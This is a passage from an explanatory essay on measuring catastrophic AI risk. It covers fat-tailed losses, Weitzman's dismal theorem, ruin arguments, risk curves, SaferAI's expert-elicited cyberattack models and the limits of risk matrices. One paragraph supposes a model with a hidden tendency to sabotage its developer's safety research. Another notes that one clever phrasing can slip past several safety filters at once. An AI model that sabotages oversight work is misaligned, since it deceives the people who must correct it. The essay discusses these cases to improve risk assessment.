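| 0.5 | infinite | $1,999 million | $19,999 million |

With a cap of a million times m, the mean is therefore about 14.8m at a = 1 and 1,999m at a = 0.5. Every mean is now finite. The cap makes no visible difference at a = 2, but at a = 0.5 a cap 100 times as high makes the mean ten times as large. A regulator who doesn't know the exponent could defend almost any figure in the table, and the recorded incidents would do little to narrow the choice.

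Fat tails also weaken the case for pooling, which is where averages otherwise work best. Suppose two insurers each cover one independent Pareto loss with a = 0.5 and a minimum of $1 million. Each has a 1 per cent chance of paying more than $10 billion. If they split both losses equally, each insurer's chance of paying more than $10 billion rises to about 1.4 per cent, and both would exceed that limit together. Chen and colleagues prove that sharing independent Pareto losses leaves each insurer worse off whenever the mean is infinite. They find a similar result for capped losses if the cap is high enough.

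### What is known about AI losses

Evidence from neighbouring fields that some losses have an infinite mean is fairly strong. A tail exponent of 1 or less implies an infinite mean, and Chen and colleagues collect published exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber risk and nuclear accidents, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. One study of more than 40,000 operational losses at banks found exponents below 1 in six of eight business lines, though only two were significantly below 1. Chen and colleagues add that nobody can be sure any real data set came from an infinite-mean model, even where such a model fits best.

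There is much less evidence about AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses appear to be rising. The most prominent case in 2022 involved an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, while in 2026 there are a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits. The proposal concludes only that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling extreme risks. Larger record losses are weak evidence of a fat tail, because the largest loss tends to rise as incidents accumulate even when the tail is thin.

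Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, notes a "dearth of empirical data on AI risk" and analyses mathematically when sudden jumps in an AI system's behaviour go together with fat-tailed outcomes. This mechanism is possible but has not yet been found in real systems. Carpenter and colleagues treat the tails of losses from AI-related attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons and military escalation as unknown, but their model of AI catastrophes assumes a finite average loss.

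A better reason to expect fat tails is that AI failures can spread or happen together. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) argues that connections between systems fatten tails, because a failure in one place can set off others. It gives the 2008 financial crisis as an example. Data since the 1980s had looked stable while banks were becoming more dependent on one another. The 10,000 companies that all use agents built on one model are in a similar position.

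This reasoning applies to some harms more than others. A chatbot that misquotes refund policies costs its owner a little money per customer, and the owner can correct the error. An engineered pandemic spreads from person to person, as the epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's data did. A fat tail is a reasonable assumption for the pandemic, but assuming one for refunds should require evidence.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

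In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman shows that the average can be infinite even though society can't lose more than everything it has. He measures how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. In a standard model, that unit is worth C^(−η), where C is future consumption and η measures risk aversion. If η = 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of what it was.

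Weitzman then considers Y, the logarithm of future consumption. If Y follows a bell curve whose spread is known, the average value of an extra unit of consumption is finite. In practice, analysts must estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, n. Averaging over all the spreads that fit those observations produces a Student's t curve. It looks much like a bell curve in the middle, but its tail shrinks only as fast as 1/|y|^(n+k), where k is the strength of prior knowledge.

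As y falls towards disaster, the probability shrinks like a power of y, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, as e^(−ηy). Exponential growth eventually outweighs any power-law decline, so the average is infinite. More data delay the point at which this growth dominates, but no finite amount of data prevents it.

The dismal theorem generalizes this result and includes a minimum level of consumption below which society doesn't survive. The minimum keeps the average finite, but the average grows without limit as the minimum approaches zero. Weitzman ties the minimum to λ, a measure of how much consumption society would trade for a lower chance of its own destruction. For an individual, λ is around 100 times yearly consumption, and Weitzman expects it to be much higher for a civilization.

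Weitzman gives the example of a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, with η = 2 and λ = 1,000. Under these assumptions, society should give up about 83 per cent of its consumption to avoid the catastrophe, but if λ is 100, the figure is 33 per cent. Nobody has a good way to choose between these values of λ, and they lead to very different policies.

Weitzman's list of possible catastrophes includes "runaway computer systems" along with asteroids and pandemics, but he considered climate change more worrying than any of them. Astronomers know a lot about asteroids from their orbits and past collisions, so n + k is high. Advanced AI seems closer to the other extreme, with few past observations and little settled theory.

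### Replies to Weitzman

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs two strong conditions: the tail must be fat enough, and utility must fall to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. In a simplified model where the probability density of consumption c behaves like c^k near zero and risk aversion is α, expected utility is finite if k + 2 − α > 0. It is finite with α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but not with α = 3.5 and k = 1.

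Nordhaus also suggests a practical test. Suppose a city is deciding how far from a fault to allow building. It plans first for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. If the safe distance levels off, the city has an answer, even if rare earthquakes strongly influenced it. If the distance keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, there is no best policy. Nordhaus looked at historical collapses in consumption and found that their tail didn't seem fat enough to produce the second result. An AI regulator could run the same test by adding ever rarer scenarios to an assessment, although the probabilities would be much more speculative than those for earthquakes.

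Other economists pointed out that Weitzman's infinity applies only to the first extra unit of future consumption. People might value that unit without limit and still stop well short of giving up everything. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, answers that this objection assumes people can send a guaranteed amount to the future. If their sacrifice only makes disaster less likely, the problem can return.

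In Millner's model, the chance of a temperature rise T falls as T^(−g), and consumption falls as T^(−γ). Expected utility is finite only if g is greater than 1 + γ(η − 1). If g = 2 and γ = 2, the value of γ in Nordhaus's climate model, then η must be below 1.5. Weitzman uses η = 2, which fails this condition. Millner concludes that the only kind of criticism that succeeds is one that rejects the assumption that utility has no lower limit.

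### Ruin and infinite severity

Taleb and colleagues give two arguments for treating irreversible global disasters differently from other harms. The first is that a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but someone who keeps taking it will almost certainly be ruined eventually. If AI companies made 100 major releases a year, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of destroying civilization, the chance of destruction over 70 years would be about 50 per cent.

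This argument is a good reason to assess a whole series of releases together, which an assessor using expected harm could also do. It applies even without a fat tail or an infinite harm, but it depends on the risk per release staying roughly constant. If the first release had a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin and each later release had half the chance of the one before, the total chance of ruin would never exceed two in 10,000.

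The second argument is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. Its expected harm is then infinite at any probability above zero, and no finite benefit can outweigh it. Taleb and colleagues conclude that cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply to such cases, and that anyone who proposes a potentially ruinous action must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

If extinction counts as infinite harm, a regulator cannot use expected harm to compare options that carry any chance of it. A one-in-ten chance of extinction and a one-in-a-billion chance both have infinite expected harm. A ban on AI would too, if there were any chance that a banned system would have prevented a pandemic that killed everyone. The regulator could instead choose whichever option has the lower chance of extinction, but would then have to spend any amount of money for the smallest reduction in that chance.

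People who worry about fat tails also disagree about which technologies could cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on genetically modified crops, while Weitzman thought them much less dangerous than climate change, partly because countless mutations have already occurred in nature. Taleb and colleagues consider the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited, although Chen and colleagues report that nuclear losses fit a model with an infinite mean. The fatness of a tail does not determine whether the damage could be global and permanent.

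The same infinity appears in work on AI safety. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, divided by the ability to cope. Nobody can recover from a permanent catastrophe, so the divisor is zero and the risk is "limitlessly great". They also argue that cutting the yearly chance of such a catastrophe tenfold is very valuable, because civilization would last ten times as long on average. This argument is sensible, but it relies on comparing probabilities and lifetimes, since the formula gives the same infinite risk before and after the cut.

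Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find this difficulty in the safety engineer's usual definition. If a release had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, they write, its severity "would appear to be infinite". They try to resolve this with the British principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable, which lets an operator stop adding safety measures when their cost would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. But no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so the principle works only if the severity is finite.

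Extinction can have a finite severity. If severity means deaths among people now alive, it is about 8 billion, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction comes to 8,000 expected deaths. An assessor who also counts everyone who would otherwise have been born will get a much larger number, which depends on how long humanity would have survived.

### Fanaticism and bounded utility

Even finite harms can overwhelm an assessment if there is no limit to how large they can be. Suppose someone imagines a scenario as bad as a billion billion deaths, and a regulator can't rule out a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of it. At that probability, its expected harm is 1,000 deaths, twice that of an even chance that 1,000 people die. Tiny chances of vast harm then dominate every choice, however strong the evidence for more ordinary dangers, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

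Nordhaus raises the same objection to Weitzman's utility function. Suppose an asteroid might hit the Earth, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus considers this unrealistic and proposes treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

That amounts to a bounded utility function, which limits how bad any outcome can be. If the limit is B, a scenario with probability p can add at most p × B to the assessment, so sufficiently unlikely scenarios stop mattering. The regulator still has to choose B, and Weitzman objects to this kind of step. The limit makes the expected harm finite, but the result may still be huge and depend on a B that nobody knows how to set.

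Bounded utility also has odd consequences near the limit. Suppose a regulator scores the badness of d billion deaths as 1 − e^(−d), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. Four billion deaths score 0.982 and eight billion score 0.9997. The regulator would prefer a 98 per cent chance of killing everyone to the certain death of half of humanity, because 0.98 × 0.9997 is slightly less than 0.982. A function that levels off more slowly would avoid that choice, but it would give more weight to remote scenarios.

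Millner adds that bounded utility for each person doesn't guarantee a bounded total for society. If some people are far more averse to catastrophe than others, the combined measure of a catastrophe's harm can still be infinite, even when those people are a vanishingly small part of the population. Bounded utility is still the best available answer to fanaticism, because it lets a regulator compare catastrophic risks using finite values. But the limit is an ethical judgement, and an assessment that uses one should state it.

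### Other ways to summarize the tail

Banks and insurers often use value at risk, the loss that they will exceed only with a stated small probability. For a Pareto distribution, this measure is finite for every exponent a. If the smallest loss is $1 million, 1 per cent of losses exceed $10 million at a = 2, $100 million at a = 1 and $10 billion at a = 0.5.

Value at risk does not measure how large the losses beyond its threshold are. For the AI release with three dangers, the 95 per cent value at risk is $200 million a year, the cost of one wave of fraud. At 99.9 per cent it is $10 billion, the cost of a grid attack. Neither figure would change if the pandemic cost $100 trillion instead of $1 trillion. A company required to keep its value at risk low could therefore accept a much worse catastrophe if it was rare enough.

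Conditional value at risk, also called expected shortfall, is the average of the losses in the worst part of the distribution. For the same release, the average over the worst 1 per cent of cases is $19.9 billion. If the pandemic cost $100 trillion, that average would be about $1 trillion, so this measure does respond to extreme damage. Cirillo and Taleb estimate an average of this kind for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people. Their corrected mean is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a mean of 13.9 million in the historical record.

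But conditional value at risk is still an average, so it has the same weakness as the mean. For a Pareto distribution it equals value at risk multiplied by a/(a − 1). At the 99 per cent level it is $724 million when a = 1.1 and $1.7 billion when a = 1.05, and it is infinite when a is 1 or less. Capping the losses makes it finite, but its value then depends on the cap.

The remaining option is to report the probability of exceeding each of several levels of damage, as a risk curve does. These probabilities are more stable than the mean. When the exponent *a* falls from 1.05 to 1, the mean goes from $21 million to infinity, while the chance that a loss exceeds $1 trillion only doubles, from one in two million to one in a million. Cirillo and Taleb note that Dutch engineers planned dams and dykes in a similar way, by studying the distribution of the highest sea levels instead of the average.

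A regulator still has to decide how much weight to give each part of the tail, and the far end remains a guess. The advantage is that readers can see where the evidence stops. For epidemics, the largest recorded toll is around 150 million deaths, so any probability given for a higher toll comes from a model.

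## Risk as a set of scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Risk curves come from a definition that Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981, when risk analysts couldn't agree on what "risk" meant. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) reports that the newly founded Society for Risk Analysis asked a committee to define the word, and that the committee gave up after four years and advised authors to define it however they liked, as long as they explained their definition.

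Kaplan and Garrick argue that anyone who asks about a risk wants answers to three questions:

- What can go wrong?
- How likely is it?
- If it does happen, what are the consequences?

A scenario s, its probability p and its damage x together make a scenario triplet, (s, p, x). Risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, ..., N

Defining risk as a set of scenarios, likelihoods and consequences still fits the official phrase "combination of probability and severity", because listing the two side by side is one way to combine them. Without the likelihoods, the set describes only a hazard.

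The set also depends on who draws it up. Kaplan and Garrick describe a case in Los Angeles where somebody put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching in was perfectly safe, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. On their view, each assessment correctly describes what that person knows.

Kaplan later added to the set a scenario in which everything goes as planned, and advised analysts to describe it first. This scenario is hard to describe for a general-purpose AI model.

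### From the list to the curve

To turn the list into a risk curve, an analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up the probabilities from the bottom. For the AI release with three dangers, this gives:

| Scenario | Probability per year | Damage | Probability of at least this much damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.5 | $200 million | 0.5101 |
| Grid attack | 0.01 | $10 billion | 0.0101 |
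| Engineered pandemic | 0.0001 | $1 trillion | 0.0001 |

On a graph, the last column looks like a staircase that descends as the damage increases. Kaplan and Garrick would smooth it, because each scenario is a category of events that cause different amounts of damage. Some waves of fraud would cost $50 million and others $900 million.

As with the Pareto losses, the expected harm is the area under the curve. The step up to $200 million contributes $102.02 million, the step from there to $10 billion contributes $98.98 million, and the last step contributes $99 million, for a total of $300 million. Many other curves give the same total. All three of these releases have an expected harm of $300 million a year:

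| Release | At least $200 million | At least $10 billion | At least $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model with three dangers | 0.5101 | 0.0101 | 0.0001 |
| A model that does exactly $300 million of damage every year | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A model whose only danger is a pandemic | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The second company could include the damage in its annual budget. The third company would probably never cause any damage, but if it did, the damage would be too large for any budget to cover.

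The damage x can also have several parts, such as deaths and lost property, in which case the curve becomes a surface. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a table from a hearing on transporting spent nuclear fuel by rail, which lists the probability that at least a certain number of people would receive at least a certain dose of radiation. The probabilities range from about 12 in a million for one person at the lowest dose to about 4 in a billion for 1,000 people at the highest dose. An AI regulator could use the same layout for deaths and privacy violations without deciding how many violations are as bad as one death. The regulator would have to decide that only when comparing two models.

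### How sure is the analyst of the curve?

The best-known risk curves of the time appeared in the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which also brought expected values into risk analysis. The curves showed how often events such as air crashes and dam failures kill at least 10 people, at least 100, and so on. The study's analysts used event trees, which start from a failure such as a broken pipe and branch into what could follow, and fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to its possible causes.

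A committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study in 1978. According to Kaplan and Garrick, the committee's main criticism concerned the uncertainty of the curves. The failure rates of many components were uncertain, so a single line on a graph could look far more reliable than the numbers used to draw it. Other critics objected that no list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick tried to answer this objection by adding a category for "other" scenarios.

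They found that whenever they presented a risk curve, someone asked how confident they were in it. The question is awkward, because the probabilities already express confidence, and it seems to ask how confident the analysts are in their confidence. To make sense of it, Kaplan and Garrick separate frequency from probability. They imagine taking the same action many times and recording how often each scenario occurs, which gives a frequency φ. Nobody has run this experiment, so the analyst doesn't know φ and describes it with a probability distribution:

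R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ)}

This is their second-level definition. Each possible set of frequencies produces its own risk curve, so the result is a family of curves. A curve labelled 90 per cent means the analyst is 90 per cent confident that the true frequency is no higher than the curve.

Suppose the analysts of the AI release are sure about fraud and grid attacks but not about the pandemic. They think there is a 90 per cent chance that its yearly frequency is 1 in 100,000, and a 10 per cent chance that it is 91 in 100,000. The average is 10 in 100,000, or 0.0001, as before.

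| Damage of at least | Lower curve (90 per cent likely) | Upper curve (10 per cent likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 0.51001 | 0.51091 | 0.5101 |
| $10 billion | 0.01001 | 0.01091 | 0.0101 |
| $1 trillion | 0.00001 | 0.00091 | 0.0001 |

The two curves almost coincide on the left of the graph but differ by a factor of 91 on the right, a pattern that the average curve does not show.

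The difference doesn't change the expected harm this year, but it affects whether to do more research. Suppose a safeguard that rules out the pandemic costs $200 million a year. The pandemic's expected harm is $100 million a year, so the safeguard looks too expensive. If researchers could find out which frequency is right, there would be a 10 per cent chance of learning that the expected harm is $910 million, and buying the safeguard would then save $710 million. The research is worth up to $71 million a year. If the analysts already knew that the frequency was 0.0001, the research would be worth nothing.

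Kaplan and Garrick use Bayes' theorem to revise the distribution as evidence comes in:

p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E)

Here p(φ) is the analyst's belief before seeing the evidence E, and p(E | φ) is the chance of seeing E if the true frequency is φ. For a fault in a power station's turbine, the analyst would combine general knowledge of the design, records from similar stations and the station's own record. An AI developer could do the same with general knowledge of language models, incidents involving similar models and the new model's own record. For the rarest events, though, the record changes the estimate very little. A hundred years without a pandemic would lower the probability of the higher frequency only from 10 per cent to about 9.2 per cent.

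They also claim that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same family of curves. This is true only if both people start from the same p(φ), and when evidence is this thin, the starting point largely determines the curves.

The imagined experiment is a more serious problem for some AI risks. Ransomware gangs make many attempts every year, so analysts could in principle count how often they succeed. But suppose the scenario is that a particular model sabotages its developer's safety research. If the model has a hidden tendency to do this, it might do so in nearly every repetition, and if not, in almost none. A 5 per cent probability would then reflect uncertainty about whether the model has the tendency, and the family would consist of one curve near 1 and one near 0. For one-time events such as a mission to Mars, Kaplan uses a plain probability without a frequency.

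### Paté-Cornell's ladder

The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell described six levels at which analysts can treat uncertainty, in a 1996 paper called *Uncertainties in Risk Analysis*. Applied to the AI release, they look like this:

| Level | What the analyst reports | For the AI release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | That a hazard exists | The model could help someone engineer a pandemic |
| 1 | The worst case | $1 trillion |
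| 2 | A plausible upper bound | $10 billion, if the analyst ignores anything rarer than 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | A best estimate | $200 million, the most likely damage |
| 4 | One risk curve | 0.5101, 0.0101 and 0.0001 |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | The lower and upper curves above |

Analysis at the low levels takes little work and is sometimes enough. For example, a developer can use a level 0 analysis to justify a filter that costs almost nothing and blocks requests about nerve agents. Problems arise when two analysts unknowingly work at different levels. One could report $1 trillion and the other $200 million for the same model without either making a mistake. The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks are close to level 0, because they show that a dangerous ability exists without estimating how often anyone would use it to do harm.

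### SaferAI's method

The research group SaferAI has tried to work much higher up the ladder. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its procedure, developed mainly for cyberattacks.

The team first chooses which cyberattack scenarios to model. Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists of each produce 560 combinations, so the team keeps a small number that are realistic, common in the past, or likely to become easier with AI. It then breaks each scenario into four factors: how many groups attempt the attack, how many attempts each group makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

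The model covers the probability of success in the most detail. If an attacker must complete every step, it multiplies the probabilities of the steps. If any one of several routes is enough, it calculates the chance that at least one works. Suppose an attacker can break in through a software flaw (30 per cent) or a stolen password (20 per cent), and must then encrypt the victim's files (50 per cent). The chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 per cent, and the chance of a successful attack is 22 per cent.

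The team then estimates a baseline, the risk if attackers get no real help from AI, from crime statistics and past cases, and an outside specialist reviews it. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team once falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a reviewer, along with the reasoning behind them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, though this was only one reviewer.

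To account for AI, the team asks experts to suppose that a certain test problem is the hardest one a model can solve, and to estimate each factor for attackers who have that model. The experts repeat this for about five problems of increasing difficulty. For each estimate, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss their answers and revise them.

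Finally, a computer simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and combines the values into an estimate of yearly damage. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of estimates.

The method suits misuse better than loss of control. Burglars and hackers were active before AI, so there is a baseline to measure against. Murray and colleagues note that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline.

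### A model of ransomware attacks

SaferAI applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the models in detail. In that model, a criminal group of about ten people attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. The group breaks in through a flaw in a public web application, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom of around $100,000.

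To estimate the baseline number of such groups, for example, the team starts with about 700 affiliates, the gangs that rent ransomware from its makers. It assumes that about 200 of these are the right size and that 40 per cent of those 200 attack companies of this size. It then assumes that 40 per cent of those attackers both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 per cent of those break in through software flaws. That leaves about 10 groups, with a range of 1 to 40.

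Several of these percentages are little more than guesses, and the team admits that its sources disagree about how many gangs both steal and encrypt. But a critic can dispute a specific estimate and see how the result changes, which a single figure for expected damage would not allow. For example, if the share of gangs that do both is 70 per cent instead of 40, the chain gives about 16 groups.

The team's best guess for attempts is 200 per group per year, with a range of 75 to 500. Together, the best guesses imply 2,000 attempts a year worldwide, while the low ends imply 75 and the high ends 20,000. This range does not yet include uncertainty about the probability of success or the damage.

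Nine security experts then estimated how much AI would change each factor. "State of the art" meant the best models of October 2025, which could solve about 55 per cent of the problems in one set of hacking tests and 12.5 per cent in a harder set. The team also considered a future model that could solve every problem in both sets. That model is probably a better guide to the stronger models released since.

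The experts' estimates imply that AI raises the expected damage in both cases. The resulting distribution is so lopsided that its mean lies above the middle half of the simulated values, so quoting only the mean would give a figure higher than most of the simulations produced.

For the other eight models, the team asked a language model to play five different experts. On the ransomware model, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human experts'. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 per cent lower. In some cases, the increase in total risk was more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with the simulated experts'.

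State-of-the-art AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models. It appeared to lower the damage from espionage by leading governments and from ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this to the simulated experts, who thought current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers and gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had.

The second reason is that the curve the simulation uses for quantities can give a lower mean even when the best guess stays the same. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the ends of the range and m is the best guess. If we treat 1 and 40 as the ends of the range, the baseline number of small-company ransomware gangs has a mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert kept the best guess of 10 but gave a range of 5 to 15, the mean would fall to 10, and the risk would appear to drop by about a quarter although the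 expert had predicted no change. The two apparent decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders anyone. The team advises against using its exact numbers to make decisions.

### Uncertain averages are not risk curves

SaferAI's models begin with scenarios, as Kaplan and Garrick recommend, but the main result is an expected yearly damage with a range around it. The range shows how unsure the experts are about that average, not how much the damage varies from year to year, so it isn't a risk curve.

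Suppose an analyst knew the exact probability and damage of each danger in the release with three dangers. The analyst would be certain that the expected harm was $300 million, so SaferAI's distribution would shrink to a single point, but the 1 in 10,000 chance of a trillion-dollar year would remain. A claim such as "we are 90 per cent confident that expected damage is below $1 billion" can therefore be true of a model that has a real chance of causing $1 trillion in damage.

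Murray and colleagues say that their method probably underestimates risk when damage is fat-tailed, and they recommend modelling the tails separately. In the cyber report, they note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. In the methodology, they also mention a possible extension with two nested simulations. The outer simulation would draw the unknown frequencies and the inner one would simulate the events, producing the family of curves that Kaplan and Garrick describe. This extension has not been built, so the models are closer to the probability-times-severity definition than their use of scenarios suggests.

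### Bands for a wider range of dangers

Nine detailed models cover only a small part of what could go wrong. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) choose breadth over detail in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They see two obstacles to using probabilistic risk assessment, the engineering tradition to which the Reactor Safety Study belongs, for AI. First, engineers can calculate a power grid's failure rate from those of its generators and transformers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. Second, an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered.

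Their workbook takes assessors through a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, the assessors write scenarios that trace how the system could lead to harm. They put each scenario's severity in one of six bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and its likelihood in one of nine. The highest likelihood band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than 1 in a trillion. Bands are a sensible choice when assessors couldn't justify choosing a probability of 0.0001 over 0.0003.

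To estimate the likelihood, assessors can divide a scenario into three factors:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose assessors put the chance that a model can help engineer a pandemic at 0.5, the chance that someone tries to use it for this at 0.02, and the chance that the attempt succeeds at 0.01. The product is 0.0001. If tests then prove that the model has the ability, the first factor rises to 1, the other two stay the same, and the probability doubles to 0.0002.

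The workbook is deliberately cautious. When assessors still disagree after discussion, they use the highest estimate they can justify, and a system's headline result is the highest risk level of any scenario. Reporting the highest level prevents an average from hiding one terrible scenario, but it also gives a model with fifty scenarios at level 7 the same headline result as a model with one. Because the estimates lean high, a regulator can't fairly weigh them against an unbiased estimate of the benefits.

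### When steps depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make a disaster look much less likely than it is. If an attack has ten steps and each succeeds 80 per cent of the time, multiplying gives a success rate of about 11 per cent. But suppose the same skill decides every step, so that a skilled attacker completes all ten and an unskilled one fails them all. If 80 per cent of attackers have the skill, the true rate is 80 per cent.

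Safeguards have the same problem. Three filters that each miss one dangerous request in 100 would together miss one in a million if their failures were independent. If the same clever phrasing gets past all three, they may together miss one in 100.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is conditional on the success of all earlier steps. The three-factor formula uses conditional probabilities for this reason, and SaferAI asks its experts to assume that the previous step has succeeded. This works only if the experts adjust their estimates accordingly. An expert told that an attacker has got past two strong defences should conclude that the attacker is probably skilled, and raise their estimate of the attacker's chance of getting past the third.

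Murray and colleagues point out that their SaferAI models also don't link the number of attackers to the probability of success, although easier attacks should attract more criminals. The simulation does draw all its values from one expert at a time, which keeps a pessimistic expert's estimates together. This captures disagreement between experts but doesn't account for how criminals respond to success.

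### What risk matrices lose

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood bands along one side, severity bands along the other, and a rating in each cell. Wisakanto and colleagues use one to combine their nine likelihood bands and six severity bands into risk levels from 0 to 9. The grid has 54 cells and only ten levels, so at least one level must cover six or more combinations of likelihood and severity.

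A risk matrix also loses detail within each cell. Suppose one cell covers probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01 and damage from $1 billion to $10 billion. Expected harm within that cell ranges from $1 million to $100 million, but every risk in it gets the same rating.

A matrix can also put two dangers in the wrong order, as it did with the fuel spills, and the boundaries between bands are one cause. Danger A has a probability of 0.009 and would cost $9 billion, so its expected harm is $81 million. Danger B has a probability of 0.011 and would cost $1.1 billion, so its expected harm is $12.1 million. If a new likelihood band starts at 0.01 and both costs fall in the same severity band, any matrix that gives the higher likelihood band a higher rating will rank B above A, although A's expected harm is almost seven times as large.

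Tony Cox proved general results of this kind in a 2008 paper, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* Matrices do worst when more frequent dangers tend to be less severe, as with the three dangers of the AI release. In such cases, they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

Wisakanto and colleagues limit this problem by also reporting how many scenarios fall in each cell and keeping a log of every scenario with the reasoning behind it. Readers who distrust the ratings can consult the log, which they couldn't do if a company published only a coloured grid. The log is close to Kaplan and Garrick's set of triplets.

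### Curves that cross

Even a perfect risk curve may not show which of two options is riskier. Suppose the company could release a different version of its model, with better protection against fraud and hacking but more knowledge of biology:

| | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least $200 million | 0.5101 | 0.1022 |
| Probability of at least $10 billion | 0.0101 | 0.0022 |
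| Probability of at least $1 trillion | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Expected harm per year | $300 million | $240 million |

The new version is better on average and much less likely to cause fraud or a blackout, but it is twice as likely to cause a pandemic. Anyone who prefers less damage to more would choose it if its curve were lower everywhere, but the curves cross, so the choice depends on how much extra weight a person gives to catastrophes.

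Kaplan and Garrick say that such risks are "not linearly comparable". The second level makes comparison harder, because each version then has a family of curves, and the families may overlap. An analyst could still rank the versions by applying a utility function and taking the average, but Kaplan and Garrick warn that this loses a great deal of information. They suggest showing decision-makers both sets of curves and how much more one design costs, then asking whether the difference in risk is worth the extra cost to them.

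## Scenarios that nobody has listed

Any list of scenarios leaves out some that nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase a critic of the Reactor Safety Study who raised this completeness problem. The critic argued that the number of possible scenarios is infinite while every analysis is finite, and worried about the scenarios that the analysts had missed. A longer list would not satisfy this critic, because it would also be finite.

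Kaplan and Garrick concede the point and add one more row to the list, number N + 1, for every scenario not already listed. The list is then complete by definition. They admit that this looks like a trick, but they think it turns an emotional question into one that analysts can work on, namely what probability to assign to the "other" row. The evidence for that probability is that nothing in the row has happened yet, since any event that had happened would have its own row.

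### Estimating the frequency of "other"

Kaplan and Garrick would use Bayes' theorem to turn this evidence into a frequency, but they don't give a worked example. Suppose unlisted disasters happen independently of one another, at a constant frequency of φ a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is:

P(no events in T years) = e^(−φT)

If an analyst starts by treating every value of φ as equally likely, the expected value of φ after T quiet years is 1/T. There is a 95 per cent chance that φ is below about 3/T, the value at which e^(−φT) equals 0.05.

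If a hundred reactors run for 30 years without an unlisted disaster, they provide 3,000 reactor-years of experience, and the upper bound is 0.001 disasters a year for each reactor. At that rate, the hundred reactors together would still have one disaster every ten years on average. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of their time, three years without an unlisted disaster give an upper bound of one a year. Even if such disasters happened once a year on average, there would be a 5 per cent chance of going three years without one.

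An analyst may also begin with an opinion. The second row below assumes an analyst who expected one disaster a century, with higher frequencies becoming steadily less likely:

| Starting belief | 3,000 reactor-years: average and upper bound | Three years of AI: average and upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every frequency equally likely | 0.0003 and 0.001 | 0.33 and 1 |
| About 0.01 a year | 0.0003 and 0.001 | 0.0097 and 0.029 |

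The starting belief barely affects the answer for the reactors but determines it for AI, because three quiet years lower the second analyst's average only from 0.01 to 0.0097.

The evidence is flawed because Kaplan and Garrick give any event that occurs its own row, so the count in the "other" row is always zero. It would be zero even if an unlisted disaster happened every month. The chance of observing zero is therefore 1 however often unlisted disasters happen, and updating on it with Bayes' theorem leaves the starting belief unchanged.

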